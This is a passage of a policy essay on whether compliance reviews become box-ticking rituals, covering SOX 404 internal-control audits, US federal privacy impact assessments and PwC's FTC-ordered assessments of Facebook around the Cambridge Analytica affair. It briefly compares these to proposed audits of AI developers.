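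An auditor who inspects 25 entries and finds both required signatures on each has good evidence that two people signed the forms, but weaker evidence that either of them compared the dates. The first standard for these audits, published in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), made the same point about payment vouchers, which an employee might sign after a cursory review or none at all. If the signature was not persuasive, the auditor was supposed to redo the check. The standard also suggested asking reviewers what errors they had found. A reviewer who had never found one might have had no errors to find, or might not know how to spot them.

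The auditor now repeats the check and finds that 3 of the 25 machines left the warehouse in January. The control has failed even though the paperwork is complete. Before calling this a material weakness, the auditor considers how large the resulting errors could be and whether another control, such as a monthly comparison of recorded sales with shipping records, would catch them. If no such control exists and the errors could be large, the company gets an adverse opinion.

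An auditor who had checked only the signatures would have called the control effective, and the company can make it tempting to check nothing else. It might add a checklist with a box for each date and store the initialed checklists where the auditor can easily find them. The records then look better even if the controller signs as quickly as before. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, since the controller is busy and the auditor has many other controls to test.

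Repeating the check would not solve every problem either, because the chief executive could order both people to sign, or the two could agree to cheat. According to the 2004 standard, collusion and management override can defeat any set of controls.

The auditor's opinion covers the company's controls as they stand on the last day of its financial year. If the auditor finds a weakness in June and the company has a better procedure running by September, there may be time to test the new procedure, and the old weakness need not appear in the opinion. A count of adverse opinions therefore misses these repairs.

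### From one standard to the next

The PCAOB adopted its first standard for control audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in March 2004. It required auditors to trace at least one transaction of every major type from its origin to its entry in the company's books, and to gather new evidence each year about the controls over every significant account.

In the early years, implementing Section 404 cost larger companies an average of $7.3 million and smaller ones $1.5 million, according to a survey that Cunningham cites. Companies complained that the standard was too prescriptive and that auditors were ticking boxes.

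The second complaint is a little surprising, since the standard required auditors to ask probing questions and not to trust a signature. A likely explanation is that it also required them to cover so much that an auditor, with hundreds of controls to test, had little time to think hard about any one of them. A signed form is the quickest thing to check.

In 2007 the SEC and the PCAOB revised the rules together. Some companies wanted auditors to do much less direct testing and mainly evaluate management's own assessment of its controls. *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) rejected this because the SEC believed that an auditor who only evaluated management's work might not learn enough to say whether management's conclusion was right. The SEC kept the auditor's direct opinion on the controls and dropped the separate opinion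 on management's assessment.

Power had described auditors shifting from examining the work itself to examining the organization's system for monitoring it. The companies' proposal would have moved them another step away from the work, to examining management's assessment of that system.

The PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 5, the basis of today's AS 2201, directs auditors to start with what could go seriously wrong in the accounts and work down to the controls that would prevent it. They can skip a control whose failure could not cause a material error. If a control has worked well in past years, they may be able to test it less. They can also rely more on a company's internal auditors if those auditors are competent and objective.

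Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that smaller companies still paid proportionately more than larger ones for the control audit under the new standard.

The board's inspectors then examined how auditors were using their new discretion. In 2010 they reviewed 309 audits by eight major firms and found that in 46 of them, or 15 percent, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion on controls. Of those 46, 32 had at least two deficiencies, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*. Financial Planning's *Accounting Board Report Highlights Audit Deficiencies* reported that another 50 audits had problems too minor to undermine the opinion, and gave a preliminary failure rate of 22 percent for the 2011 inspections.

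In October 2013 the board issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, a warning to the whole profession. The Accountant reported that inspectors were still finding similarly high levels of deficiencies. One problem area was how auditors tested management reviews, in which a senior person looks over figures and approves them. The controller's signature in the example above is this kind of control.

An opinion without enough evidence behind it can still be correct. Inspectors also tend to choose audits where they expect trouble, so the 15 percent figure is not an estimate for all audits. The 2010 inspections were the first full review of audits under Standard No. 5. Without a comparable review of earlier audits, it is hard to blame the new standard, because auditors may not have gathered better evidence when they were filling in more forms.

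### Weaknesses that companies reported too late

Section 404 was supposed to warn investors before a company's accounts turned out to be wrong. One way to check whether it did is to look at what companies with wrong accounts had earlier said about their controls.

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had corrected published figures. They included only companies that could be shown to have had control weaknesses when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness at the time. The others, and their auditors, had told investors that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

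Some of these companies probably didn't know about their weaknesses. Auditors treat a restatement as one sign of a material weakness, so a flaw that was easy to miss before a restatement may be obvious afterward. But the differences between companies that reported their weaknesses and those that didn't suggest that incentives mattered too. Companies were less likely to report weaknesses if they needed to raise money, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report them if their auditors put in more effort or if they had recently changed their auditor or managers.

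The sample also leaves out cases where the law worked. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company fixes it before anything goes wrong, there is no restatement, so the company is not in the study. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses did not lead to restatements.

More recent figures show no improvement. Cunningham quotes the Center for Audit Quality, which found that between 2013 and 2022 only 8 to 26 percent of control reports issued before a serious restatement had identified at least one of the accounting issues behind it. Like the earlier figures, these leave out control reports that were not followed by a restatement.

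Rice and Weber next worked with Biyu Wu to study whether companies were penalized for not reporting weaknesses in their controls. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted to weaknesses once they restated.

Companies that had given an earlier warning fared worse than those that had not. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release about the study, they were about 6 percent more likely to face SEC action, 5 to 10 percent more likely to face class-action lawsuits, and 15 to 26 percent more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief within a year. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction. They found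 much the same result when they looked only at cases with evidence of intentional misreporting.

A manager who has reported a weakness may find it hard to claim later not to have known about it, because the report gives the SEC and shareholders' lawyers a dated document to use. A manager who never looked hard for weaknesses has a better excuse. This gives managers a modern legal reason to do what Meyer and Rowan predicted in 1977, which is to avoid collecting information that might expose a gap between procedure and practice.

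Companies that gave warnings may also have had deeper problems that the researchers could not measure. And the study can't show whether staying silent benefits a company overall, because a company that reports a weakness and repairs it may avoid a restatement. It does show that after a restatement, regulators and investors have not singled out the companies that failed to warn them. Rice, Weber and Wu argue for stricter enforcement but concede that judgments about controls are hard to police.

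### How often auditors say no

In fiscal year 2021, auditors issued 197 adverse opinions on companies' internal controls, 5.8 percent of all such opinions, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022). At companies exempt from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls, managers reported ineffective controls in 38.4 percent of cases.

Companies exempt from the internal-control audit are mostly small, and the weakness they report most often is a shortage of trained accountants. A company with two people in its accounting department can't easily have one person record every payment and another check it. These companies' reports of weaknesses therefore aren't evidence that managers are more honest when no auditor is watching.

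The rate of adverse opinions is much higher at companies going through the audit for the first time. In 2021, 28.4 percent of first opinions were adverse, a record. The figure had been at least 10 percent in every year since 2004 except 2009 and 2012. Since the overall rate is lower, many companies seem to repair their controls after a first adverse opinion. But young companies would have hired more accountants as they grew anyway, and some of the weakest may have been sold or gone out of business.

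Another study followed 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Cunningham cites it as a sign of failure, because 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness three years later. The study also found that 59 percent had corrected the problem within a year. The figures don't show how many would have done so without the law, so it's unclear whether this is a good result.

### Companies on either side of the line

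The size cutoffs in the law give researchers something that students of environmental review mostly lack, a comparison group.

When Section 404 took effect in 2004, US companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying. Companies just above and just below that line should otherwise be fairly similar. Iliev (2010) compared them in *The effect of SOX section 404* and found that the law led companies to report their earnings more conservatively. As Cunningham describes the study, companies that had to comply recorded lower accruals, which are sums a company books before any cash changes hands, such as estimated losses from customers who will never pay. Managers who want to report higher earnings can make such estimates more optimistic.

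This is some of the best evidence that Section 404 was more than a ritual, because the published numbers changed. However, Iliev also found that compliance was costly and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Conservative earnings can also be inaccurate, because a company may be too pessimistic about its customers.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the auditor's opinion from that of management's assessment, because the small US companies could put off all of Section 404. Most of the political argument is about the auditor's opinion alone. Iliev's study also drew on foreign companies, some of which could delay only the auditor's opinion.

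Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that companies exempt from an auditor's review of their internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies to get this figure (freewritings.law, 2018). They also estimated that some exempt companies wrongly reported effective controls and left the underlying problems in place, which lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million. Investors also learned about the problems late, which delayed an estimated $935 million fall in market value.

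The fairer comparison is between $719 million of harm and $388 million of savings, which still counts against the exemption. Adding the last two figures would put the harm at $1.65 billion, but a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money between investors, because people who buy shares during the delay overpay the people who sell to them. The comparison depends on estimates of which companies were misreporting and what they would have earned if they had fixed their controls, both of which are much harder to measure than audit fees.

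The small savings were also spread across shareholders in every exempt company, while the large losses fell on shareholders in a minority of them. Investors choosing shares could not easily tell which companies those were.

The most recent natural experiment, by contrast, found no evidence that exempting companies from the audit made their controls or accounts worse. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million, and *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, compared how companies just below and just above that line changed afterward. Few of the exempt companies chose to keep buying the audit, which suggests that they did not think it was worth the price.

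Part of this result is ambiguous, because a company may report fewer material weaknesses when no auditor is looking for them. But the researchers also found no increase in misstatements or unusual accruals, which is harder to explain that way. Companies with so little revenue, such as biotechnology firms still developing their first drug, may have simple enough accounts that the extra audit adds little. If so, both studies could be right about the companies they examined.

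The GAO made its own comparison using a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among the exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. This comparison is less informative because the sample, as the GAO warns, does not represent all companies, and because smaller companies tend to have weaker controls whether or not an auditor tests them.

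### Controls built for the auditor

Cunningham told Congress, citing Power's book, that companies had come to design their controls to be auditable instead of effective. He called for reform that went beyond "ritual compliance". But his complaint is closer to what Power calls colonization, because he thinks the audit has changed how companies and auditors work, and for the worse. Documenting controls takes up hours that audit teams could have spent on difficult accounting judgments, which often lead to restatements.

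His evidence for this is mostly indirect. He relies partly on what practitioners report, and he points out that restatements remain common, with 479 in 2024. But that is almost three-quarters fewer than the 1,788 in 2006, while the number of public companies has fallen by only about two-fifths since the Act. The 2006 peak may partly reflect old errors that auditors found once they started looking at controls. Restatement counts are a poor measure for either side, because they leave out errors that companies never discover.

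Cunningham also acknowledges contrary findings, including Iliev's study and research showing that the quality of a company's reported earnings improves after it corrects a material weakness disclosed under Section 404. A skeptic could reply that companies that fix their controls are often improving in other ways too. The audit firms EY and Deloitte, which are well placed to know but are also paid to do control audits, say these audits find weaknesses that an ordinary audit of the accounts can miss.

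I think both readings are partly right, because they concern different uses of the audit. The case against it is strongest on early warning, since most companies that later restated their accounts had not told investors about the weaknesses behind their errors. The best evidence for it comes from inside companies, where managers have reported more cautious earnings and repaired some of the weaknesses that auditors found. These repairs are hard to see from outside, and a company that makes them before the end of the year may receive the same clean opinion as one that never had a problem.

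The inspection results explain how the audit could be better at getting controls fixed than at informing investors. An auditor who checks shipping dates may find the early sales and get the control fixed, while one who checks only signatures will miss them. Both can issue the same opinion, so investors can't tell the two audits apart and depend on someone who can look through the auditor's files.

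### Exemptions and oversight in 2026

Congress and the SEC have repeatedly reduced the number of companies that need the auditor's opinion. In 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. In 2012 it also exempted, for up to five years, most newly listed companies with revenue below a limit that is now $1.235 billion. The SEC added an exemption for low-revenue companies in 2020, and slightly more than half of the companies in Audit Analytics' 2021 figures filed only management's report.

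Losing an exemption has a noticeable but not ruinous cost for most companies. The GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the first year and then generally leveled off. Some companies still try to stay below the cutoff for losing an exemption. Cunningham cites evidence that they pay larger dividends, buy back shares or borrow instead of issuing stock. The requirement can therefore change how a company finances itself without improving its accounts, and researchers who use the cutoffs have to account for companies that chose which side to be on.

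On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. About 81 percent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis, including those already exempt, would not need the auditor's opinion by default, according to the law professor Georgiev (2026). In a comment letter, he supported simplifying the rules but opposed the proposal. He argued that Congress had meant the exemption for young companies to be temporary, and that the SEC would make it permanent for any company that stayed below the new size limit.

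Audit firms have their own reason to object to the change, since they stand to lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report described in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). At the end of October, the SEC had not adopted the change, and critics were still urging its chairman to withdraw it.

In June, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis set out plans to overhaul the board's inspections and its new standard for quality control at audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor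 advocate and other offices*).

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's enforcement work is becoming more specialized. In November the board created five units to investigate particular kinds of misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It also approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and a plan running to 2030 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

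The inspections may matter more than the size of the budget. Investors learned from inspectors, who had opened the files, that 46 audit opinions lacked enough evidence. If the board inspects less closely, auditors will have less reason to repeat a check instead of just signing off on it, and outsiders will find it harder to notice if auditors stop repeating checks.

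## Privacy impact assessments in US federal agencies

A federal agency writes its own privacy impact assessment, one of its own officials approves it, and outsiders have rarely managed to challenge the result in court. Environmental reviews and audits of companies' internal controls face much more outside scrutiny. Opponents of a dam can sue over its environmental review, and inspectors can open an accounting firm's files to see how it tested a company's controls.

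Congress required privacy impact assessments in Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, modeling them roughly on environmental impact statements. Agencies were moving records and services online. The bill's sponsors thought this need not harm privacy if agencies addressed the risks when they first designed a system, as Bamberger and Mulligan recount in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008).

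### What an agency has to assess

An agency must do a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys information technology that handles identifiable information about members of the public, or before it starts collecting such information electronically from ten or more people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending plans, specified what an assessment must cover in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003). It told agencies to describe what they would collect and why, who would receive it, whether people could decline to provide it, and how the agency would protect it.

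A change to an existing system can also require an assessment if it creates new privacy risks. Merging two databases is one example, because the combined records may reveal things about a person that neither set did alone. For a major system, the agency must also analyze the alternatives and explain its final design.

The guidance also requires each agency to state what choices it made about the system as a result of the assessment. This requirement is close to the test for ritual compliance, and is more direct than any in the other reviews described so far. But the agency is reporting on itself, and has an obvious reason to credit the assessment with choices it would have made anyway.

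The agency's chief information officer, or another official chosen by the agency's head, has to approve the assessment. The approving official can't be the person buying the system or the person who conducted the assessment. The agency then sends a copy to OMB with its budget request and publishes it, unless publication would reveal sensitive information or create a security risk.

Some systems are exempt, including national security systems and those that hold information only about government employees and contractors. For simple, routine databases, an agency may fill in a checklist or template.

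OMB had leverage at first because it could hold up a project's funding. Route Fifty's *Serious about privacy* (2004) reported that agencies submitted more than 300 assessments in the first round, and that OMB thought few of them had adequately considered privacy risks. When a project arrived without an assessment, OMB sometimes sent back the whole business case. The Internal Revenue Service had its own rule that a program manager could not proceed without an assessment.

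These rules resemble the control mechanisms that made some environmental assessments effective, but holding up a project over a missing document only ensures that the agency produces the document. Making the system safer takes someone who reads the document and can object to the design. Bamberger and Mulligan, two law professors at Berkeley, found that OMB had few such people. The Bush administration did not keep the post of chief counselor for privacy that its predecessor had created at OMB, and left the work to a policy analyst with little authority to challenge agencies.

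The public was poorly placed to help. The Act does not require an agency to consult anyone outside the government, and in 2006 a federal court let the Transportation Security Administration withhold its draft assessments because the agency had not yet made a decision. People outside an agency may therefore see an assessment only when it is too late to influence the basic design.

### Two agencies and their radio tags

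Bamberger and Mulligan compared two agencies that adopted the same basic technology, radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, for travel documents at about the same time. A scanner can read the data on such a chip without touching the document.

The State Department proposed a passport with a radio chip that stored the holder's photo and the information printed on the data page. The privacy assessment for the passport was seven paragraphs long and took up a page and a half. It did not mention radio chips, identify any risks or discuss alternatives.

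State Department officials had been discussing at least one risk, "skimming", or reading a chip without the holder's knowledge, since January 2003. Yet they did not order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after they had finished the assessment. That same month the department proposed to leave the data unencrypted, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the page. But a thief has to get hold of a passport to read the page, while an unprotected chip might let someone with a radio reader pick out the Americans in a crowd.

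The Department of Homeland Security planned to use electronic tags in US-VISIT, a program for recording when foreign visitors enter and leave the country. The form that visitors carry would contain a tag, so that readers at land borders could register their departure. The tag would hold only a number, which officials could match to a record in the department's database.

Homeland Security published two privacy assessments of US-VISIT, totaling 41 or 48 pages (Bamberger and Mulligan give both figures). They described how data would move through the system and who could see it, charted the threats and remedies, and explained the design. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the work high-quality and a possible model for other security systems. The assessments were also voluntary, since OMB's guidance let agencies choose whether to assess systems that held information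 only about foreign visitors.

### Why Homeland Security did more

Bamberger and Mulligan give three reasons for the difference, starting with the person in charge. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security required it to have a privacy officer, the first such post Congress had created in a federal agency. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who took the job, was well known in the profession, reported directly to the secretary and had his support. She insisted that neither he nor the White House could edit her office's assessments, and she prevailed.

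At State, the responsible official was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. He left in 2005, and the post stayed vacant for more than a year. Some career staff below him knew a lot about privacy, but none had Kelly's rank or independence.

The second reason was Kelly's staff. She hired technologists as well as lawyers and placed privacy officers inside the department's operating units, including US-VISIT. They could raise a problem while engineers were still designing the system. The Army Corps of Engineers had gained a similar advantage when it hired environmental specialists in the 1970s.

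The third was outside scrutiny. Kelly met with privacy and immigration groups, and the department reflected their concerns in its later assessments and the program's design. She also persuaded the secretary to create an advisory committee of privacy and security experts that met quarterly and could question officials from anywhere in the department. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research suggesting that people think harder about possible objections when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know.

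The committee cannot be the reason the assessments were good, however, because both date from 2004 and the department did not announce its first members until February 2005. Pressure from Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, fits the dates better. In December 2003 he publicly accused the department of violating the act by not doing an assessment of US-VISIT's biometric technology. Bamberger and Mulligan mention this only in a footnote, but the accusation may have given Kelly a useful argument inside the department.

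### What happened to the passport and the tags

The State Department, whose assessment was poor, changed its passport design considerably after public criticism. It put shielding material in the cover, added a lock so that only authorized readers could access the chip, and encrypted the transmission. These changes helped delay the passport by a year.

There is no sign that the privacy assessment led State to add protections to the passport's radio chip. State was issuing a new regulation, so it had to publish a proposal and invite comments, and critics used that opportunity. An agency that is only buying a computer system often doesn't have to issue a regulation, so a weak assessment might go unchallenged. The comments also came late, and State never properly considered whether a passport needed a radio chip at all.

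The Homeland Security secretary abandoned the tags in February 2007 because they did not serve their purpose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reported that they could not show whether the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. A tag identifies a form, which anybody can carry across the border. Tests at five crossings had also revealed reliability problems.

Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessments contributed greatly to the scrutiny that led to this decision. The assessments may have helped, since people who must describe a system in detail are more likely to notice that it won't work. But the tags would probably have failed their field tests without any privacy review, so the cancellation is weak evidence that the assessments made a difference. The changes that followed Kelly's meetings are better evidence, though no one has published a dated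 design from before the meetings to compare with the later one.

The agencies also differed in ways largely unrelated to their privacy staff. State was following standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization and may have had less freedom to design its own chip. Homeland Security was a new department still forming its routines.

US-VISIT was also not typical of Homeland Security. According to figures for fiscal year 2006, the department lacked a complete and current privacy impact assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported assessing 151 percent of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. Anyone judging the two departments by these counts would have concluded that State protected privacy better.

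Still, a 76 percent gap is too large to dismiss as a counting problem. Kelly's office may have concentrated on prominent programs such as US-VISIT and left most of the others alone. Her influence was also hard to pass on. A new secretary moved some authority over privacy to a central policy office, and after Kelly resigned, her post had no permanent holder for ten months. Her successor had less experience of privacy policy and asserted the office's authority less. The law required a privacy officer throughout, so that requirement alone did not produce what Kelly achieved.

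### Assessments written after the decision

Government auditors kept finding that assessments were missing, thin or late. Bamberger and Mulligan cite a 2005 GAO report on agencies that searched large databases for patterns. The FBI had done no assessment of its system. The Internal Revenue Service was widely considered a leader in privacy and did not let projects proceed without an assessment, but the assessment of its system did not adequately address what the law required.

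In 2007 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks. GAO warned that the department might later have to add protections at considerable cost. That expense gives an agency a reason to play down problems it finds after a system is running.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, has collected many more examples. EPIC (2024) described a program in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement tracks immigrants with ankle monitors and a facial-recognition app. The program ran for nearly twenty years before the agency published a privacy impact assessment of it. The agency maintained that an assessment of a different system had covered the program until then.

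According to EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*, OMB tells agencies to continue the privacy analysis throughout a system's life. A recent date may therefore reflect an update to an older assessment rather than neglect, though a first assessment after two decades is much harder to defend.

EPIC also looks for failures and sues over them, so its examples do not show how common they are. In a more informative GAO survey, which EPIC cites, only 6 of 24 agencies said they always began assessments early enough to affect a system's design. An agency that started on time in nine cases out of ten would not have met that standard, but the agencies were reporting on themselves and probably erred on the generous side. Only half said they could regularly hold staff accountable for a late assessment.

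Practice can vary even within one organization. The USPS describes its compliance with the Act's privacy provisions as voluntary, yet its privacy chief told Route Fifty for *OMB sets new data privacy regulations* (2003) that officials signed off on the assessment before they signed a contract for a new system. In 2021, however, EPIC sued the Postal Service's law enforcement arm for producing no assessment of a program that monitored protesters' social media posts. Susan Pandy's *An Examination of the Privacy Impact Assessment* (2013) used interviews and documents to compare the Postal Service with the Department of Veterans Affairs. Pandy found that the two approached the task differently, and looked for explanations in their administrative capacity and professionalism.

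In January 2024, OMB asked for advice on improving privacy impact assessments. More than two dozen organizations replied in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to OMB on Privacy Impact Assessments* (2024) that the assessments had become an "optional box-checking exercise". EPIC separately urged OMB to tell agencies that they must assess a system before switching it on. The Federal Privacy Council, which brings together agencies' privacy officials, still lists the 2003 memo as guidance.

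### Who can sue

Courts made agencies take environmental impact statements seriously, and in principle they could have done the same for privacy impact assessments. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote in 2008, nobody had yet challenged a privacy assessment in court. EPIC later tried several times and mostly lost on standing, the requirement that the person suing has suffered a real injury that a court can remedy.

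In 2017 EPIC sued a presidential commission that was collecting voter records from the states without first doing an assessment. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Section 208 protects the privacy of individuals, and that EPIC, as an organization, had no such interest. EPIC then sued over a planned citizenship question on the 2020 census, this time relying on its members' interests. The same court ruled in 2019 that the lack of an assessment had not by itself injured the members' privacy.

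EPIC counts both disputes as partial successes, because the commission's data was eventually deleted and the government dropped the census question. The government's decision to drop the question had more to do with a separate case, in which the Supreme Court had blocked it for other reasons.

A dam is easier to challenge in court than a government database, because a person who fishes in the river can describe exactly what the dam would take away. Someone whose name is in a database may not know it is there, and may not be able to show any harm until the data leaks or an official misuses it, when it is too late for an assessment to help.

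The same difficulty arose in 2025, after the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal government, began using a new system in January to email the entire civilian workforce. Employees sued because the office had not published a privacy assessment. The office published one in early February but argued that the law did not require one for a system about government employees. A judge then declined to halt the system because the employees had not shown that they were likely to have standing. The lawsuit seems to have prompted the assessment within two weeks, but the system was already running by then.

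### A regulator that can forbid the project

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organization must assess any planned use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. If it can't bring the risk down, it must consult an outside regulator, the national data protection authority, before going ahead. The authority can give advice, demand changes or forbid the processing.

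This rule is a stronger control than anything in Section 208, but the organization has some influence over whether it applies. For example, a hospital that wants to share patient records with a software company need not consult anyone if its own assessors conclude that encryption has reduced the risk from high to moderate. The rule therefore gives organizations a reason to understate the risk as well as to reduce it.

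### Paper trails

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) doubts that even strong privacy laws are working, drawing on Edelman's theory of how organizations come to define the laws that govern them. Privacy rules are often vague, so a company's lawyers and compliance staff decide what the rules mean in practice. The GDPR is concerned with risks to the people whose data a company holds, but Waldman found that the staff often think about risks to the company, such as fines and lawsuits. A company whose staff think this way may treat an assessment as a paper trail to show that it followed the procedure.

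Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and studied the firms that sell compliance software. Staff at three large technology companies told him they often relied on checklists. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Another engineer thought the privacy team had not wanted to get in the way.

Waldman concedes that many privacy professionals work hard for users, and that checklists and policies can help when a company takes them seriously. He also sees advantages in thinking about the company's own risk, because a possible fine of 4 percent of worldwide revenue gets executives' attention. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that regulators' guidance gradually gives the GDPR's vague terms a definite meaning. Waldman replies that companies interpret the law first, and that their habits may be entrenched before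 a regulator or court reaches the question.

His evidence is stronger on how symbolic compliance happens than on how common it is. He did not choose his interviewees at random, and the remarks from the two former engineers date from 2016, before the GDPR took effect. An engineer whose work the privacy team never stopped might also have learned to avoid designs it would reject. US-VISIT is evidence that assessments do not have to become symbolic, since Kelly's staff used the same kind of document to bring outside objections into the design. But Kelly's staff had access to the engineers and the support of the secretary, and a company can buy a template without giving its privacy staff either.

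## Facebook's privacy assessments under Federal Trade Commission orders

Since 2012 a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy program at regular intervals. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) did the early assessments. In 2017 it found Facebook's privacy controls effective over a two-year period in which Facebook executives had learned that a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, had misused user data.

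PwC judged Facebook against a program that Facebook had designed. Similarly, under Illinois's audit law and the federal FRONTIER bill, auditors would judge AI developers against the developers' own frameworks.

### The 2012 order

The FTC made several allegations that Facebook had misled users about privacy. One concerned "Verified Apps", a badge for programs that other companies ran on Facebook's site. In 2009 Facebook charged most developers $375 for the badge and told users that these apps had passed a detailed review. According to the FTC (2012), Facebook had done no more to check the security of the roughly 254 apps with badges than it had for other apps. Facebook denied the allegations but agreed to settle.

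The order finalized in 2012 prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required it to have a "comprehensive privacy program". The company had to put someone in charge, identify foreseeable risks, design and test reasonable controls for them, and adjust the program as the business changed. Facebook largely decided which risks to list and which controls to adopt.

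The FTC order required an outside assessor to examine Facebook's privacy controls over the first 180 days and then over each two-year period for twenty years. Facebook chose the assessor, and the FTC could reject its choice. Each report had to assess whether the controls were adequate, explaining why they suited Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data and how they met the order's requirements. The assessor also had to certify that the controls had worked well enough throughout the period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. The order did not say what should happen if the assessor couldn't certify this.

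Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but could keep the later ones unless the agency asked for them.

One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, dissented, partly because he doubted that the order fully covered apps run by other companies. The majority replied that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own promises about it.

### PwC's reports and Cambridge Analytica

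PwC's second assessment covered February 12, 2013, to February 11, 2015, and its third covered the next two years. During both periods, app developer Aleksandr Kogan collected data that went to Cambridge Analytica, from people who used his app and from their Facebook friends. EPIC, which obtained the assessments through public records requests, dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016. It affected an estimated 87 million users.

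Facebook's executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated the data, but the company did not tell the affected users at the time, CBS News reported. On April 12, 2017, PwC issued its opinion that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The affair became a public scandal in March 2018, and the FTC confirmed that month that it was investigating.

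The published report does not show whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018). If Facebook did not, PwC's methods depended too heavily on what the company chose to disclose, and if it did, PwC knew about an enormous misuse of data and still gave a clean opinion.

FTC staff followed up on the reports in June 2015 and June 2017, asking how PwC had treated companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed them on. PwC explained in 2015 that its assessment covered affiliates that still operated independently only where they used Facebook's controls. The staff's questions were sensible, but they did not concern outside app developers.

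### How the controls passed

In a letter to the agency, Facebook (2015) described its privacy program as nine "assertions", or statements by managers about what the program does, supported by 61 controls. PwC tested the controls behind each assertion. It based its 2017 opinion on the program "set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

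Accountants call this kind of examination an attestation. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, studied the published assessments of Facebook and Google. She argued that attestation can become circular, because managers assert that their program is reasonable and the assessor then certifies it based on that assertion. She quoted a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump over "a bar of their own design".

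Facebook could have used a detailed set of privacy principles published by the accountants' professional body. It had claimed to use them as a benchmark, but Gray found that its assertions bore no resemblance to them. PwC also had to explain why the controls suited Facebook. It answered that Facebook's managers had developed the criteria based on the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The order called for an independent judgment of adequacy, but PwC mostly left that judgment to Facebook, which made the assessment close to a compliance audit.

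A company can pass such an audit while its users' data leaks. Suppose one control requires every app developer to accept terms that forbid selling users' data. The assessor picks 40 developers at random, finds that all 40 accepted the terms, and concludes that the control works. That finding is accurate even if one of the 40 has already sold the data, because the control only required developers to accept the terms. Catching the sale would take a different control, such as checking what developers do with the data. If the company left that control out of its program, an assessor who tests only the listed controls will not notice that it is missing.

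Facebook had a contractual right to audit app developers. Gray cites a former employee, Sandy Parakilas, who said he tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use that right.

Gray also saw no sign that the companies had mapped how personal data moved through their systems and out to others, which is usually a central part of a privacy audit. At Facebook, a complete map would have included the app developers. But Gray was working from heavily redacted public copies, so some of what she thought was missing may have been redacted. More than half of the 2017 report's 54 pages were completely blacked out.

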